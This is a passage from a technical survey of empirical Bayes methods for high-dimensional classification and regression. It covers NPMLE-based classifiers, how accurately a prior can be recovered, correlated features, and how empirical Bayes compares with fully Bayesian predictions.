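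Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, prove a similar result with a different cause. They show that the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to 1/2 when p/n tends to infinity because the rule uses an estimated covariance matrix. This matrix cannot be inverted when there are fewer cases than features, and the usual substitute for the inverse confines the rule to a subspace that captures only a small part of the difference between the means. Their naive Bayes rule avoids the problem by treating the features as independent. Noise in the estimated means does not accumulate in their theorem because they assume that the means shrink along the list of features in a way known beforehand, and they shrink the estimates to match.

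### Squared error and separation

An empirical Bayes classifier keeps all p features instead of discarding some. It treats the differences αⱼ as draws from an unknown distribution, estimates that distribution from all the features together, and replaces each raw difference with a posterior mean.

Better estimates of α give a better classifier for a geometric reason. Let V be the distance between the two classes' average scores once the weights have been scaled to length 1. With the threshold at the midpoint, the error rate is Φ(−V/2), and V equals ‖α‖ times the cosine of the angle between α̂ and α. The sine of that angle is at most ‖α̂ − α‖/‖α‖, so

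V² ≥ ‖α‖² − ‖α̂ − α‖²

whenever the estimation error is smaller than the separation. Every unit of squared error that the analyst removes therefore raises this guaranteed minimum for V² by one unit. For posterior means under the true prior, and with many features, the two sides are nearly equal.

Shrinkage under a normal prior centred at zero leaves the labels unchanged, as in the worked example of the first section. If the true differences are drawn from a single normal distribution, even an analyst who knows its variance can do no better than by using the raw averages, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.0013 is due entirely to the shortage of data and includes no regret.

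The prior helps when it has a different shape. Suppose the separation of 6 comes from 100 features that differ by 0.6 each, while the other 9,900 do not differ. Under this prior, the posterior means have a total squared error of about 29, so V² is about 7 and the error rate is about 0.09. The error rate with the raw averages is still 0.27.

### Greenshtein and Park's linear rule

Greenshtein and Park (2009), in *Application of Non Parametric Empirical Bayes Estimation to High Dimensional Classification*, put this idea into practice without estimating the prior explicitly. They divide each difference between class averages by its standard error, which gives values zⱼ with noise of variance 1. If g is the density of the z values across all features, the posterior mean of the standardised difference is

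δ(z) = z + g′(z)/g(z)

The formula moves each value towards the side where other values are more common. For a normal g centred at zero, it gives the same constant shrinkage factor as the worked example. For other shapes, the shrinkage depends on z. Suppose 1% of the standardised differences equal 4 and the rest are zero. A feature with z = 2 then has a posterior mean of 0.04, and one with z = 4 has a posterior mean of 3.87. The second feature therefore gets about 97 times the weight of the first, compared with twice the weight under constant shrinkage.

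Greenshtein and Park estimate g and its slope with a kernel smoother, which places a normal bump on each observed z and averages the bumps. They set the bump width to 0.3, close to 1/√(log p) for the dimensions they study. The classifier is linear. Its weights are the posterior means, and its threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two training classes. No weight is exactly zero, so the classifier can use many weak features that a selection method would discard.

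They motivate the rule by arguing that, among weight vectors of length 1, the one with the smallest squared error also has the largest V, but they prove no bound on the error rate. They also warn that comparing procedures by average V can mislead when error rates are very low, because the normal distribution has thin tails and a slightly smaller V then multiplies the error rate.

### Dicker and Zhao's rule

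Dicker and Zhao (2014), in *Nonparametric empirical Bayes and maximum likelihood estimation for high-dimensional data analysis*, estimate the prior itself, and they estimate one for each class. The means of the p features in class +1 are draws from an unknown distribution F⁺, and those in class −1 are independent draws from F⁻. The rule has five steps:

1. Average each feature within each class. If class k has n_k cases, each average has noise of variance 1/n_k.
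2. For each class, place K + 1 equally spaced points between the smallest and the largest of its p averages. Find the probabilities on these points that maximise the marginal likelihood of the averages. The result is an approximate NPMLE.
3. For each feature and class, use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities in light of that feature's own average. This gives a posterior for the feature's mean.
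4. Compute the predictive density of a new measurement, which is a mixture of normal curves with variance 1, centred at the grid points and weighted by the posterior.
5. For a new case, take the ratio of the two predictive densities at each of its p measurements and multiply the ratios together. Predict +1 if the product, with class +1 on top, exceeds (1 − π̂)/π̂. Dicker and Zhao set π̂ to 1/2.

The second step used to be the obstacle. In theory the exact NPMLE puts all its probability on at most p points, but their locations are unknown, and a search over both locations and probabilities can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Fixing the points in advance leaves only the probabilities wᵢ, and the quantity to maximise is

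Σⱼ log Σᵢ wᵢ φ_k(x̄ⱼ − uᵢ)

where x̄ⱼ is the average of feature j, uᵢ is a grid point and φ_k is the normal density with variance 1/n_k. The inner sum is linear in the probabilities and the logarithm is concave, so this is a convex optimisation problem with no false peaks. Koenker and Mizera proposed the grid method, and Koenker's software solves it for tens of thousands of features and hundreds of grid points. Unlike the kernel smoother, the NPMLE has no width to tune.

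### Why the best rule is not linear

Fisher's linear discriminant is optimal when the means are known. When they are uncertain, the best rule averages the density of the new measurement over the posterior for each mean. The averaged density is generally not normal, because it combines normal curves with different centres.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 in class −1, while in class +1 its mean is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. A measurement x multiplies the odds of class +1 by

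1/2 + (1/2) e^(0.6x − 0.18)

For x = 3, the correct contribution to the log-odds is 1.11, but a linear discriminant that plugs in the posterior mean of 0.3 adds 0.86. For x = −3, the correct contribution is −0.56 and the linear discriminant adds −0.95. The correct contribution cannot fall below log(1/2) = −0.69, because the feature may not differ between the classes, whereas the linear score falls without limit as x decreases. Under normal priors with equal posterior variances in both classes, the quadratic terms cancel and the best rule is linear.

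Dicker and Zhao list two differences between their rule and Greenshtein and Park's: theirs approximates the curved rule instead of the linear one, and it uses the NPMLE instead of a kernel smoother. Their rule also fits a separate prior to each class, which matters in their main simulation because all the means in class −1 are zero. A prior fitted to that class can capture this, which removes the noise in its averages and halves the variance of the estimated differences. In the example with 100 differences of 0.6, a linear rule given both priors has an error rate of about 0.018, compared with 0.09 for one given only the distribution of the differences. Dicker and Zhao's rule reached 0.018 in simulation, so the separate priors probably contribute more here than the curvature does.

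Estimating a separate prior for each class can also hurt. Genes differ greatly in their typical activity, and for most genes that level is nearly the same in both classes. Each class's prior is then very broad and shrinks the estimates very little. The model also treats a gene's two means as independent, although they are usually nearly equal. The noise then accumulates much as it does with raw averages. Subtracting each gene's overall average removes the typical level, but with equal class sizes it also makes the two class averages exact negatives of each other, which again contradicts the independence assumption. Greenshtein and Park's rule avoids this problem because it works with the differences between the class averages.

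### How accurately the data determine the prior

Dicker and Zhao prove a rate for the approximate NPMLE in a model with noise of variance 1. The theorem compares the density of the observed averages implied by the estimated prior with the true density. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for densities f and g is the square root of ∫(√f − √g)². If the true prior has compact support, meaning that it puts no probability outside some bounded interval, and the grid has about √p points, the distance is at most of order

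log(p)/√p

For p = 10,000, this bound is 0.09 times an unknown constant. The bound matches the best one that Dicker and Zhao knew of for the exact NPMLE, and is only a factor of log p above the usual rate for a problem with one unknown parameter. Accuracy improves with the number of features because each feature supplies another draw from the prior.

In the proof, moving the prior's probability onto a grid changes the density of the observations by at most a constant times the grid spacing. When the prior is bounded, the p observations span a range that grows only like √(log p), so √p points are enough to make the spacing smaller than the statistical error. Koenker and Mizera had suggested 300 points without a theoretical justification. By this reasoning, 300 should be enough for up to about 90,000 features.

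An accurate density for each feature does not guarantee an accurate classifier, because the rule multiplies p ratios and squared Hellinger distances can add up across features. At the proven rate, the sum could be as large as p × log²(p)/p = log²(p), which does not go to zero. Bounding the error rate using the estimated prior therefore requires a further argument. In the journal version, *High-dimensional classification via nonparametric empirical Bayes and maximum likelihood inference*, Dicker and Zhao (2016) use their results on the approximate NPMLE to help control the misclassification rate of one of their classifiers.

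For a linear rule, the regret theorems of the previous section give a rough estimate of the error added by estimating the prior. With a bounded prior, the total squared error from this estimation is of order (log p/log log p)² in units of the noise variance. For p = 10,000 this is about 17, or 1.4 after multiplying by the noise variance of 4/n = 0.08. The total squared noise in the raw differences is 800. If the unknown constant were 1, V² in the example with 100 differences of 0.6 would fall from 7.1 to 5.7, and the error rate would rise by about three percentage points, from 0.09 to about 0.12. Using the raw averages raises it by eighteen points.

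### From estimation error to optimal classification

*An Empirical Bayes Approach for High Dimensional Classification* (Ouyang and Liang, 2017) proves a direct link between the error in the estimated mean difference and the misclassification rate. It assumes that only s of the p features differ between the classes. Let C be the squared separation after dividing each feature by its standard deviation, and let ε be the expected squared error on the s informative features, measured in units of the noise in the estimated differences. The theorems cover estimators that set a difference to zero when its standardised value is below a cut-off.

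A classifier is "asymptotically optimal" if its worst-case error divided by that of the best rule tends to 1. It is "asymptotically sub-optimal", which is still a favourable result, if the difference between the two errors tends to 0. In the first theorem, C must be large compared with both ε/n and √(sε)/n, and nC must tend to infinity. The classifier is then asymptotically optimal if C approaches a finite limit and asymptotically sub-optimal if C tends to infinity. The second theorem gives asymptotic optimality even when C tends to infinity, provided that εC and √(sε) are both small compared with n. Both theorems also require log p to be small compared with n, so the number of features may grow almost exponentially with the sample size.

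The extra condition on C is needed because the ratio of errors is hard to keep near 1 when the best error is tiny, as with the very strong signals in the previous section. Suppose estimation error reduces V by 5%. At a separation of 2, the error rate rises from 0.159 to 0.171, a ratio of 1.08. At a separation of 10, it rises from 0.0000003 to 0.000001, which is a negligible difference but a ratio of about 3.5.

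Ouyang and Liang estimate the prior with a Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions that favours a small number of clusters, and include a cluster at exactly zero. When signals are very rare, their algorithm sometimes puts the whole estimated prior at zero, so they split the features at random into batches and average the estimates. The total squared error of this method is of order s log(p/s), so C only needs to be large compared with (s/n) log(p/s). For raw averages, C has to exceed the order of √(p/n). With p = 10,000 and 25 cases in each class, √(p/n) is 20 if n counts the cases per class, while (s/n) log(p/s) is 2.8 for ten informative features and 18 for a hundred. By this measure, the advantage almost disappears at a hundred informative features. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the calculation above gave a large improvement with that many.

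The theorems require exact zeros, which the plain posterior mean does not produce, so they do not cover Ouyang and Liang's own basic classifier or Greenshtein and Park's. Ouyang and Liang's sparse version sets a difference to zero when the posterior probability that it is zero exceeds 1/2. The cut-off must also grow faster than √(log p), which it does if the informative differences keep a fixed size as n grows, but not if they stay near the limit of detection. Ouyang and Liang point out that zeroing the small raw differences and keeping the large ones also meets all the technical conditions. The theorems therefore require accurate estimates for the informative features, however obtained, and do not show that an estimated prior is necessary.

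### Correlated features

All three rules treat the features as independent, although genes that work together have correlated activity. Bickel and Levina bound the cost when the means are known. Let K be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, so that K = 1 means no correlation. If the best rule has error Φ(−z), the rule that ignores correlation has error at most

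Φ(−z × 2√K/(1 + K))

For a best error of 5%, the bound is 17% at K = 10 and 28% at K = 30, which is Bickel and Levina's rough figure for a leukaemia data set. They expect typical performance to be better than this worst case. If every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, K grows in proportion to p, so the bound becomes useless when p is large. With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 features, K is about 1,100 and the bound is 46%.

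Ouyang and Liang allow correlated features as long as the largest eigenvalue stays bounded. They judge optimality by comparing their rule's worst-case error with that of the best rule. The best rule has its highest error when the mean difference lies along the direction in which the features vary together most, and in that case ignoring the correlations does not increase the error. A classifier that ignores them can therefore be optimal in this sense and still do much worse than the best rule for other mean differences.

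Correlation between features also affects the estimated prior and the stated probabilities. *Learning from a lot* describes a similar rule by Efron and lists independence between the standardised differences among its assumptions. Without independence, p differences carry less information about the prior than p separate draws, and the log(p)/√p rate no longer follows. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) addresses estimation under correlated noise. Dicker and Zhao's rule also counts the same evidence several times when features are correlated. If every feature appeared twice, the log-odds would double. With equal class proportions, the labels would stay the same, but the classifier would become overconfident. *High-dimensional linear discriminant analysis using nonparametric methods* (2021) relaxes the independence assumption by estimating the mean vector and the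 covariance matrix together.

### Unknown variances

Dicker and Zhao derive their rule for features with a known variance of 1, and Greenshtein and Park start from a known common variance. On real data, both replace the true variances with sample variances. Ouyang and Liang's theorems allow for unknown variances, because the largest relative error among the p sample variances tends to zero when log p is small compared with n. With 50 cases and 10,000 features, that error is still large. Even if the data are exactly normal, the sample variances range from about 0.4 to 2 times the true values.

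Features whose variance is underestimated look more informative than they are. With known variances, about 0.6 of 10,000 standardised differences fall above 4 or below −4 by chance alone. With estimated variances, about 2 do with 25 cases per class, and about 8 with ten per class. A method that assumes normal noise treats these extreme values as evidence of real differences, and the NPMLE may assign some probability to differences that large. *Nonparametric Mean and Variance Adaptive Classification Rule for High-Dimensional Data* (2024) develops an NPMLE-based classifier for features with unequal variances.

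### Priors without bounded support

Dicker and Zhao's rate requires a prior with compact support. Without it, the computation can also suffer, because the grid runs from the smallest to the largest average and a single extreme feature stretches it. With 100 intervals and averages that span 8 standard errors, the grid points are 0.08 standard errors apart. If one feature lies 1,000 standard errors from the rest, the spacing grows to about 10 standard errors, and nearly all the other features fall between two neighbouring points. The estimated prior then cannot distinguish a feature with no difference from one with a difference of 4 standard errors. The theorem's √p equally spaced points no longer suffice in this case, but an analyst can avoid the problem by using more points or spacing them unevenly.

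## Theorems on recovering the prior of regression weights

The classifiers in the previous section have a separate noisy average for each unknown mean, so the marginal likelihood is a product of p factors. In logistic or linear regression, every label or response depends on the score θ·x, and therefore on all p weights, so the marginal likelihood is an integral over p dimensions that generally does not factorise. If the prior can set weights to exactly zero, the marginal likelihood becomes a sum over all 2^p sets of nonzero weights, about 10^30 terms for 100 features. According to *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025), the gradient of the log marginal likelihood needs only p terms. For example, if the hyperparameter is the share w of nonzero weights, the gradient depends on each weight's posterior probability of being nonzero, and w equals the average of these p probabilities at the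 maximum. The probabilities still have to come from sampling or an approximation.

Most theorems about estimating this prior are for linear regression, where the response equals the score plus normal noise. These include the main results on variational estimation and the method of moments. A third method, composite likelihood, has a theorem that also covers nonlinear responses, but the theorem's smoothness conditions exclude yes-or-no labels. The theorems that cover logistic regression concern a different kind of data-dependent prior, which does not estimate the distribution of the weights.

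### A prior mixed with copies of itself

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a simple design in *Empirical Bayes linear regression in high dimensions*. They split the features into groups of size b. Each response is the sum of one group's b weights, divided by √b, plus noise. To recover the prior, the analyst has to remove the noise and undo the summing. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to normal for large b, whatever the shape of the prior.

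Suppose b = 100 and the noise has variance 1. The fourth moment of a response is 11.98 if the weights are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 12 if they are standard normal. Even the best test needs about a million responses before this difference reaches one standard error. The difference also matters little for predicting similar cases, because their scores are sums of the same kind and have nearly the same distribution under both priors.

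Labels contain less information about the prior than responses do. If each group supplies one label and the prior is symmetric around zero, the labels are independent and each is positive with probability 1/2 whatever the prior variance, so they contain no information about the prior. Only cases that share features provide this information, because their labels agree more often when the weights are large relative to the noise.

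### The variational estimator

*Parametric Mean-Field Empirical Bayes in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Lee and Deb, 2026) studies priors with a fixed number of hyperparameters, such as a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the n cases together give about as much information on each weight as one direct observation of it with noise variance σ². Adding cases therefore never makes the estimate of an individual weight precise, but the p weights together still determine the hyperparameters.

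The weights are dependent under the exact posterior. Lee and Deb replace it with the best approximation under which the weights are independent, which gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. They then drop the remaining interactions between features, which are small when p is much smaller than n, leaving a sum of p one-dimensional terms. In effect, they correlate each feature with the response, treat the result as a noisy measurement of that feature's weight alone, and maximise the product of the p marginal likelihoods.

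Dropping the interactions biases the estimated prior variance upward. Two unrelated features have a chance correlation of about 1/√n, so each measurement also includes small contributions from the other weights. These contributions add variance proportional to p/n, which inflates the estimate. With standard normal weights, noise variance 1, 10,000 cases and 1,000 features, the estimate averages about 1.1 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

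Lee and Deb prove that the error in the hyperparameters is at most of order

1/√p + p/n

The first term is sampling error and the second is bias. They are equal when p = n^(2/3), which is 464 features for 10,000 cases and 10,000 for a million. If p grows more slowly than this, the error multiplied by √p tends to a normal distribution. For priors with bounded support, Lee and Deb also prove that this distribution has the smallest possible variance. If p grows faster than n^(2/3) but more slowly than n, the bias dominates and the error shrinks only as fast as p/n. The error multiplied by n/p then tends to a fixed number instead of a normal distribution.

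The slower rate is a weakness of the estimator, since a simple method based on the moments of the least-squares weights still has an error of order 1/√p whenever p grows more slowly than n. Lee and Deb correct the estimator by subtracting its bias, calculated at the estimated hyperparameters. In the example, the correction is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, which lowers the estimate to 0.99. The corrected estimator has the same normal limit as long as p grows more slowly than n^(3/4).

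The uncorrected estimator also does well in simulations with n = p². With 200 features and a prior that mixes two normal distributions with unknown centres, the estimator's squared error was 0.028, compared with 0.187 for the method of moments.

### When the estimated prior gives the right posterior for a score

A classifier uses the posterior of a new case's score, so errors in the prior matter only if they change that posterior. Lee and Deb study a projection q·θ, where q is a fixed vector of length 1 with no dominant entry. They compare its posterior under the estimated prior with its posterior under the true one, for bounded priors and p growing more slowly than n^(2/3). In general, the two merge only if

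γ = (q₁ + … + q_p)/√p

tends to zero. The reason is that an error of order 1/√p in a hyperparameter can shift all the posterior means in the same direction. If the entries of q have mixed signs, the shifts cancel. If they are all positive, the shifts add up to an error as large as the posterior's own standard deviation.

When the prior is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the noise has variance 1, and q has equal entries, γ = 1. The posterior variance of q·θ is 0.5, and the error in the estimated prior mean adds another 0.5. A nominal 90% interval that ignores this error contains q·θ only about 76% of the time. Lee and Deb's corrected interval includes the extra variance, so it is wider by a factor of √2. The correction is unnecessary when the data determine the weights precisely, because the two posteriors then agree closely.

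For the score of a new case, q is x divided by its length, and γ is the mean of the case's features divided by their root mean square. If the features are centred and independent, γ is about 1/√p, or 0.01 for 10,000 features, so the estimated prior gives nearly the right posterior. If the features are all positive, γ does not tend to zero as p grows. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, γ is 0.87, and the 90% interval in the example contains the score about 79% of the time. The error in the prior mean shifts the scores of all such cases in the same direction, which has much the same effect as a wrong cut-off between the classes.

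This inference goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes that the training features have mean zero. If they were all positive instead, every response would include a multiple of the sum of the weights. The training data would then determine that sum precisely, and the prior would have little effect on it. The risk therefore arises when a new input is shifted relative to the training data, for instance because a different laboratory's machine reads every gene too high.

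Even then, the damage to a classifier is probably limited. The usual priors are symmetric around zero, and an error in the variance of such a prior doesn't shift the posterior means in a common direction. Consistent with this, the corrected interval for equal entries in Lee and Deb's simulations was no wider than the one based on the true prior when the prior was a symmetric spike-and-slab with 200 features, but more than twice as wide when the weights were 0 or 1. Scores are also small in this regime. With 10,000 cases, 400 features and unit noise, the shift in the normal example has a standard deviation of at most 0.14. In a probit model, where the label is the sign of the score plus standard normal noise, a shift of that size changes the probability by at most 0.06.

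### The method of moments

Lee and Deb's theorems require more cases than features. Fan and colleagues estimate the prior with fewer cases than features, by recovering its moments one at a time. Let X be the matrix with one row per case and y the vector of responses. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the prior mean by regressing the responses on the sum of each case's features, and subtract its effect from the responses.
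2. Estimate the prior variance by (‖Xᵀy‖² − σ²‖X‖²)/‖XᵀX‖², where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.
3. For the k-th moment, sum a polynomial of degree k in the correlation between each feature and the response, chosen so that the noise cancels on average. The expected sum is a known multiple of the k-th moment plus terms that involve only lower moments. Subtract those terms and divide by the multiple.
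4. Find a distribution with the estimated moments.

The division in the second step removes the variational estimator's bias. In the example with 10,000 cases and 1,000 features, ‖XᵀX‖² is about 1,100, but the variational estimator in effect divides by 1,000.

Under mild conditions on the features, the prior's mean and variance can be estimated with error of order one over the square root of n or p, whichever is smaller, for any ratio of n to p. These two moments are enough to determine a normal prior. Higher moments require more data. For the third moment and independent normal features, n has to be large compared with p^(2/3), which is 464 for 10,000 features. Fan and colleagues conjecture that the k-th moment requires n to be large compared with p^(1−1/k). A prior with three possible weight values is determined by its first five moments, so the conjectured figure for 10,000 features is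 1,585, ignoring constants.

For any prior with normal-like tails, the method is consistent if n ≥ p^(1−o(1)), so n can be smaller than p, but not by a factor of a fixed power of p. Convergence is extremely slow. The number of moments in the theorem grows at most in proportion to √(log N/log log N), where N is the smaller of n and p. For N = 1,000,000, the square root is about 2.3, which is then multiplied by a small constant.

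Fan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the prior from fewer cases. If n is at most p^(1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then there are two different priors whose responses are almost impossible to tell apart. These priors have many equal moments, so sums of weights drawn from them have nearly identical distributions. The lower bound also applies to probit classification. Probit labels are the signs of the responses in a linear regression with unit noise, so they contain no more information about the prior than the responses do.

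Recovering the prior from so few cases doesn't make the classifier accurate. Fan and colleagues note that with p features, n cases and standard normal weights, the total squared error of the best estimate is at least p − n. For 464 cases and 10,000 features, over 95% of the variance in the weights stays unexplained. If new cases have independent features of equal variance, the correlation between the classifier's score and the true score would then be at most about 0.22. The error rate would be about 43% or more even if the labels had no noise.

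In simulations by Fan and colleagues with n equal to half of p, an approximate posterior mean computed with the estimated prior had lower squared error than ridge regression when the weights were sparse or equal to ±1. The two methods had similar error for a prior with two humps, and ridge regression had slightly lower error for a normal prior, which corresponds to its penalty.

### Gradient-flow estimators

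Gradient-flow estimators use the full marginal likelihood instead of moments or one-dimensional terms. They update the weights and the prior together in small steps. Each step moves the weights towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise, so that the weights become samples from the posterior. It also moves the prior towards the distribution of the current weights.

Fan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the exact maximiser of the full likelihood over all priors recovers the prior when n is at least a fixed fraction of p, and that its total squared-error regret is small compared with p. This maximiser is difficult to compute because the likelihood can have several peaks. In their simulations, gradient flow from an uninformative start often had a higher error than the method of moments, especially for sparse and two-humped priors. Starting from the moment estimate improved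 gradient flow substantially, and in most settings the combination was better than moments alone. In Lee and Deb's two-normal simulation, a related algorithm with hyperparameters had a squared error of 0.089, between those of the variational and moment methods.

### Treating correlated estimates as independent

Han and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model*, use a simpler method, which they call composite marginal likelihood. When there are at least as many cases as features, least squares gives an estimate of every weight. Each estimate equals the true weight plus normal noise, as with the class averages in the previous section, except that the noise is correlated across features. They fit the NPMLE as if the estimates were independent, using each estimate's own standard error.

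The correlations reduce the amount of information but do not bias the result. Let ‖Cor‖ be the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the noise. The effective sample size is

p* = p/‖Cor‖

which is p for independent noise and 1 for perfectly correlated noise. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the estimated density of the observations is 1/√p* in Hellinger distance, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. The theorem requires the standard errors to stay within fixed bounds. With 10,000 features in blocks of ten and a noise correlation of 0.5 within each block, ‖Cor‖ is 5.5 and p* is about 1,800.

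The relevant correlations are between the estimation errors, and they differ from the correlations between the features. The previous section showed that a rule that ignores correlation can do very badly when every pair of features has correlation 0.1. Least squares removes the common component, and its errors are nearly uncorrelated if n is much larger than p. Having too few cases causes more trouble. For independent normal features and c = p/n, the largest eigenvalue of the errors' correlation matrix is approximately (1 + √c)/(1 − √c), which is 1.9 at c = 0.1, 5.8 at c = 0.5 and 38 at c = 0.9.

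### Why prediction can be accurate when the prior is not

As with independent observations, the prior is much harder to recover than the density. Han and Zhang prove that its error shrinks only like 1/√(log p*). Without logarithmic factors and constants, the two rates compare as follows:

| Effective sample size p* | Density of the observations | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

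Prediction depends mainly on the density, and Han and Zhang prove that the squared-error regret per weight is of order 1/p*, up to logarithmic factors. Their benchmark is the best rule that estimates each weight from its own least-squares value. A full posterior also uses the correlations, so its error can be lower than the benchmark's even when the prior is known exactly. For pairs of standard normal weights with unit noise and a noise correlation of 0.9, the squared error per weight is 0.50 for the benchmark and 0.37 for the full posterior.

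A more general argument applies to any classifier that averages over a posterior, including logistic regression. Suppose two priors give nearly the same joint distribution for the training labels and one further label, so that no event differs in probability by more than ε. The predicted probabilities for the further label then differ by at most 2ε on average over training sets drawn from the true prior. By the inequality in the first section, using the wrong prior adds at most 4ε to the error rate. So if two priors are nearly indistinguishable even with one more label, choosing the wrong one has little effect on predicting that label. This holds for new cases that resemble the training cases. A case with a single nonzero feature is different because its score depends on only one weight, whose distribution depends on the shape of the prior.

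### From responses to labels

Han and Zhang extend the method to single-index models, such as logistic and probit classification, in which the response is any function of the score θ·x and some noise. The function does not have to be estimated. They take one gradient step on a chosen loss from an initial weight vector, then correct the result. With squared loss and a start at zero, this amounts to correlating each feature with the response, after adjusting for correlations between the features. If the features are normally distributed, each resulting value is approximately the true weight times a constant δ, plus normal noise. The composite likelihood method then estimates the distribution of these scaled weights.

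The theorem applies when n and p are proportional, and the error in the density is of order p^(−1/4) + 1/√p*, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features the first term is 0.1. Han and Zhang observed roughly this slower rate in simulations with a smooth S-shaped response. However, the theorem requires the response to change smoothly with the score when the noise is held fixed, and a label jumps from −1 to +1. Han and Zhang say that this formally excludes logistic regression, though they believe a smoothing argument would include it. The same jump excludes probit classification.

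When the function is unknown, the method cannot recover the scale of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving the scores inside the function leaves the data unchanged. The scale affects the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels, so an analyst who needs probabilities has to obtain the scale another way, for example by temperature scaling.

In a probit model the link function is known, so the scale is identifiable in principle. If the scores have standard deviation s, the correlation between label and score is 0.80 s/√(1 + s²). It is 0.56 for s = 1, 0.71 for s = 2 and 0.78 for s = 5. The correlation levels off as s grows, so when the classes are easy to separate, a small error in the measured correlation causes a large error in the estimated scale and hence in the classifier's confidence.

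### Data-centred priors for logistic regression

The theorems that apply directly to logistic regression assume that only a few weights are nonzero. They build on *Empirical Bayes posterior concentration in sparse high-dimensional linear models* (Martin, Mess and Walker, 2014), which uses the data to choose the centre of the prior. A normal prior centred at zero can shrink large weights too much because its tails are thin. Priors with heavier tails avoid this but make computation harder. If the prior is centred near the right value, its tails hardly matter.

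*Empirical Bayes inference in sparse high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Tang and Martin, 2023) extends the idea to logistic and probit regression. The prior assigns a probability to each set S of nonzero weights, with much higher probability on small sets. Given S, the weights are normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate for that set, with a variance of order 1/n. Because the data enter both the prior and the likelihood, Tang and Martin raise the likelihood to a power slightly below 1.

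Under conditions on the features and the sparsity, they prove that the posterior concentrates around the true weights at the best known rate, with squared error of order s log(p)/n for s nonzero weights, p features and n cases. They also give conditions under which the posterior identifies which weights are nonzero and its credible intervals have the right coverage in large samples. For a classifier, concentration means that the error rate approaches the oracle error. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the excess error is at most half the average absolute error in the score. With five nonzero weights, 10,000 independent features of variance 1 and 1,000 cases, this bound is about 0.09 if the unknown constant in the rate is 1.

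This differs from using the data to estimate a prior shared by all the weights. The hyperparameters that control sparsity and spread are fixed by hand, so the theorems do not show what is lost by estimating them. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* estimates such hyperparameters in linear regression. It gives each group of features its own probability that a weight is nonzero, which can identify the right set of features in settings where a method that ignores the groups cannot.

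Sampling over sets of features becomes slow when p is large. Tang and Martin (2025), in *Variational empirical Bayes variable selection in high-dimensional logistic regression*, therefore approximate the posterior over S by giving each feature its own independent probability of being included. They prove that if the exact posterior puts nearly all its probability on the true set, so does the approximation. This follows because an approximation that puts all its probability on the true set is then very close to the exact posterior, and the best approximation must be at least as close.

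The condition on the exact posterior comes from *Advances in Bayesian model selection consistency for high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2024). Besides technical assumptions, it requires s log p to be small compared with n and every nonzero weight to exceed a constant times √(log(p)/n). For 1,000 cases and 10,000 features, this square root is about 0.10.

In Tang and Martin's simulations, the method selected few false features but missed many weak ones. With 250 cases, 500 features and five large weights, it found 96% of the relevant features, and 3% of the features it selected were false. For the five competing Bayesian methods, between 43% and 93% of the selected features were false. With 15 weights spread between −2 and 2, the method found only 30% of the relevant features, while the competitors found 51% to 68% but also selected many more false ones. Both kinds of mistake can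 raise a classifier's error rate, which these simulations did not measure.

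## Theorems and counterexamples comparing estimated and averaged hyperparameters

Many analysts use an empirical Bayes classifier in place of a fully Bayesian one because it requires less computation. The two nearly agree when the marginal likelihood has a single sharp peak, and a short expansion gives the size of the remaining difference.

### A single sharp peak

Let t be the logarithm of the hyperparameter and f(t) the probability of a positive label for some new case at that value. The empirical Bayes classifier predicts f(t̂), where t̂ is the peak of the marginal likelihood. The fully Bayesian classifier averages f over the posterior for t. Expanding f around t̂ gives

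f_FB − f_EB ≈ b f′(t̂) + ½ v f″(t̂)

where v is the posterior variance of t and b is the distance from t̂ to its posterior mean. If every feature contributes information about the hyperparameter, b and v both shrink like 1/p, and so does the difference between the classifiers.

In the worked example of the first section, the hyperparameter is the variance A of the p feature means, S is the sum of the squared estimates, and B = A/(1 + A) is the shrinkage factor. The posterior variance of log A is about 2/(pB²). If S = 2p, the estimated B is 0.5 for any p. Averaging over A with a flat prior gives a mean B of 0.61 for 10 features, 0.51 for 100 and 0.501 for 1,000. The predictions are close even with 10 features, where estimating A gives a probability of 0.87 for the input with z·x = 20 and averaging over it gives 0.89.

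The expansion requires a single peak that is narrow compared with the scale on which f changes. The peak must also lie in the interior of the allowed range, because the slope of the marginal likelihood is zero only at an interior peak.

### Merging with a fixed number of parameters

Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, ask when the two posteriors become indistinguishable as cases accumulate and the number of parameters stays fixed. With enough data the likelihood concentrates around the true parameters θ₀, and the marginal likelihood is approximately

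p(D | λ) ≈ p(θ₀ | λ) × C(D)

where C(D) is the same for every λ. Maximising it therefore selects the prior with the highest density at the true parameters. If the true weights are 3 and 4 and the prior is normal around zero, the selected prior variance approaches (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5.

Petrone and colleagues prove strong merging, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors assign to any event tends to zero. Their theorem has three main conditions:

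- The likelihood of parameters away from the truth becomes exponentially small relative to the likelihood of the truth.
- The highest prior density that any λ gives to the true parameters is finite, and it changes continuously around them.
- The values of λ that achieve this density lie in the interior of the allowed range, and other values do clearly worse.

Weak merging is enough for a classifier. It requires the averages of every bounded, continuous function of the weights to agree in the limit, and σ(θ·x) is such a function for a given input x. For independent draws from one distribution, weak merging with every Bayesian posterior is equivalent to consistency, which means that the empirical Bayes posterior concentrates on the true parameters whatever they are. But in this regime any two reasonable fixed priors also lead to the same predictions in the limit, so the theorem is little help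 when there are as many features as cases.

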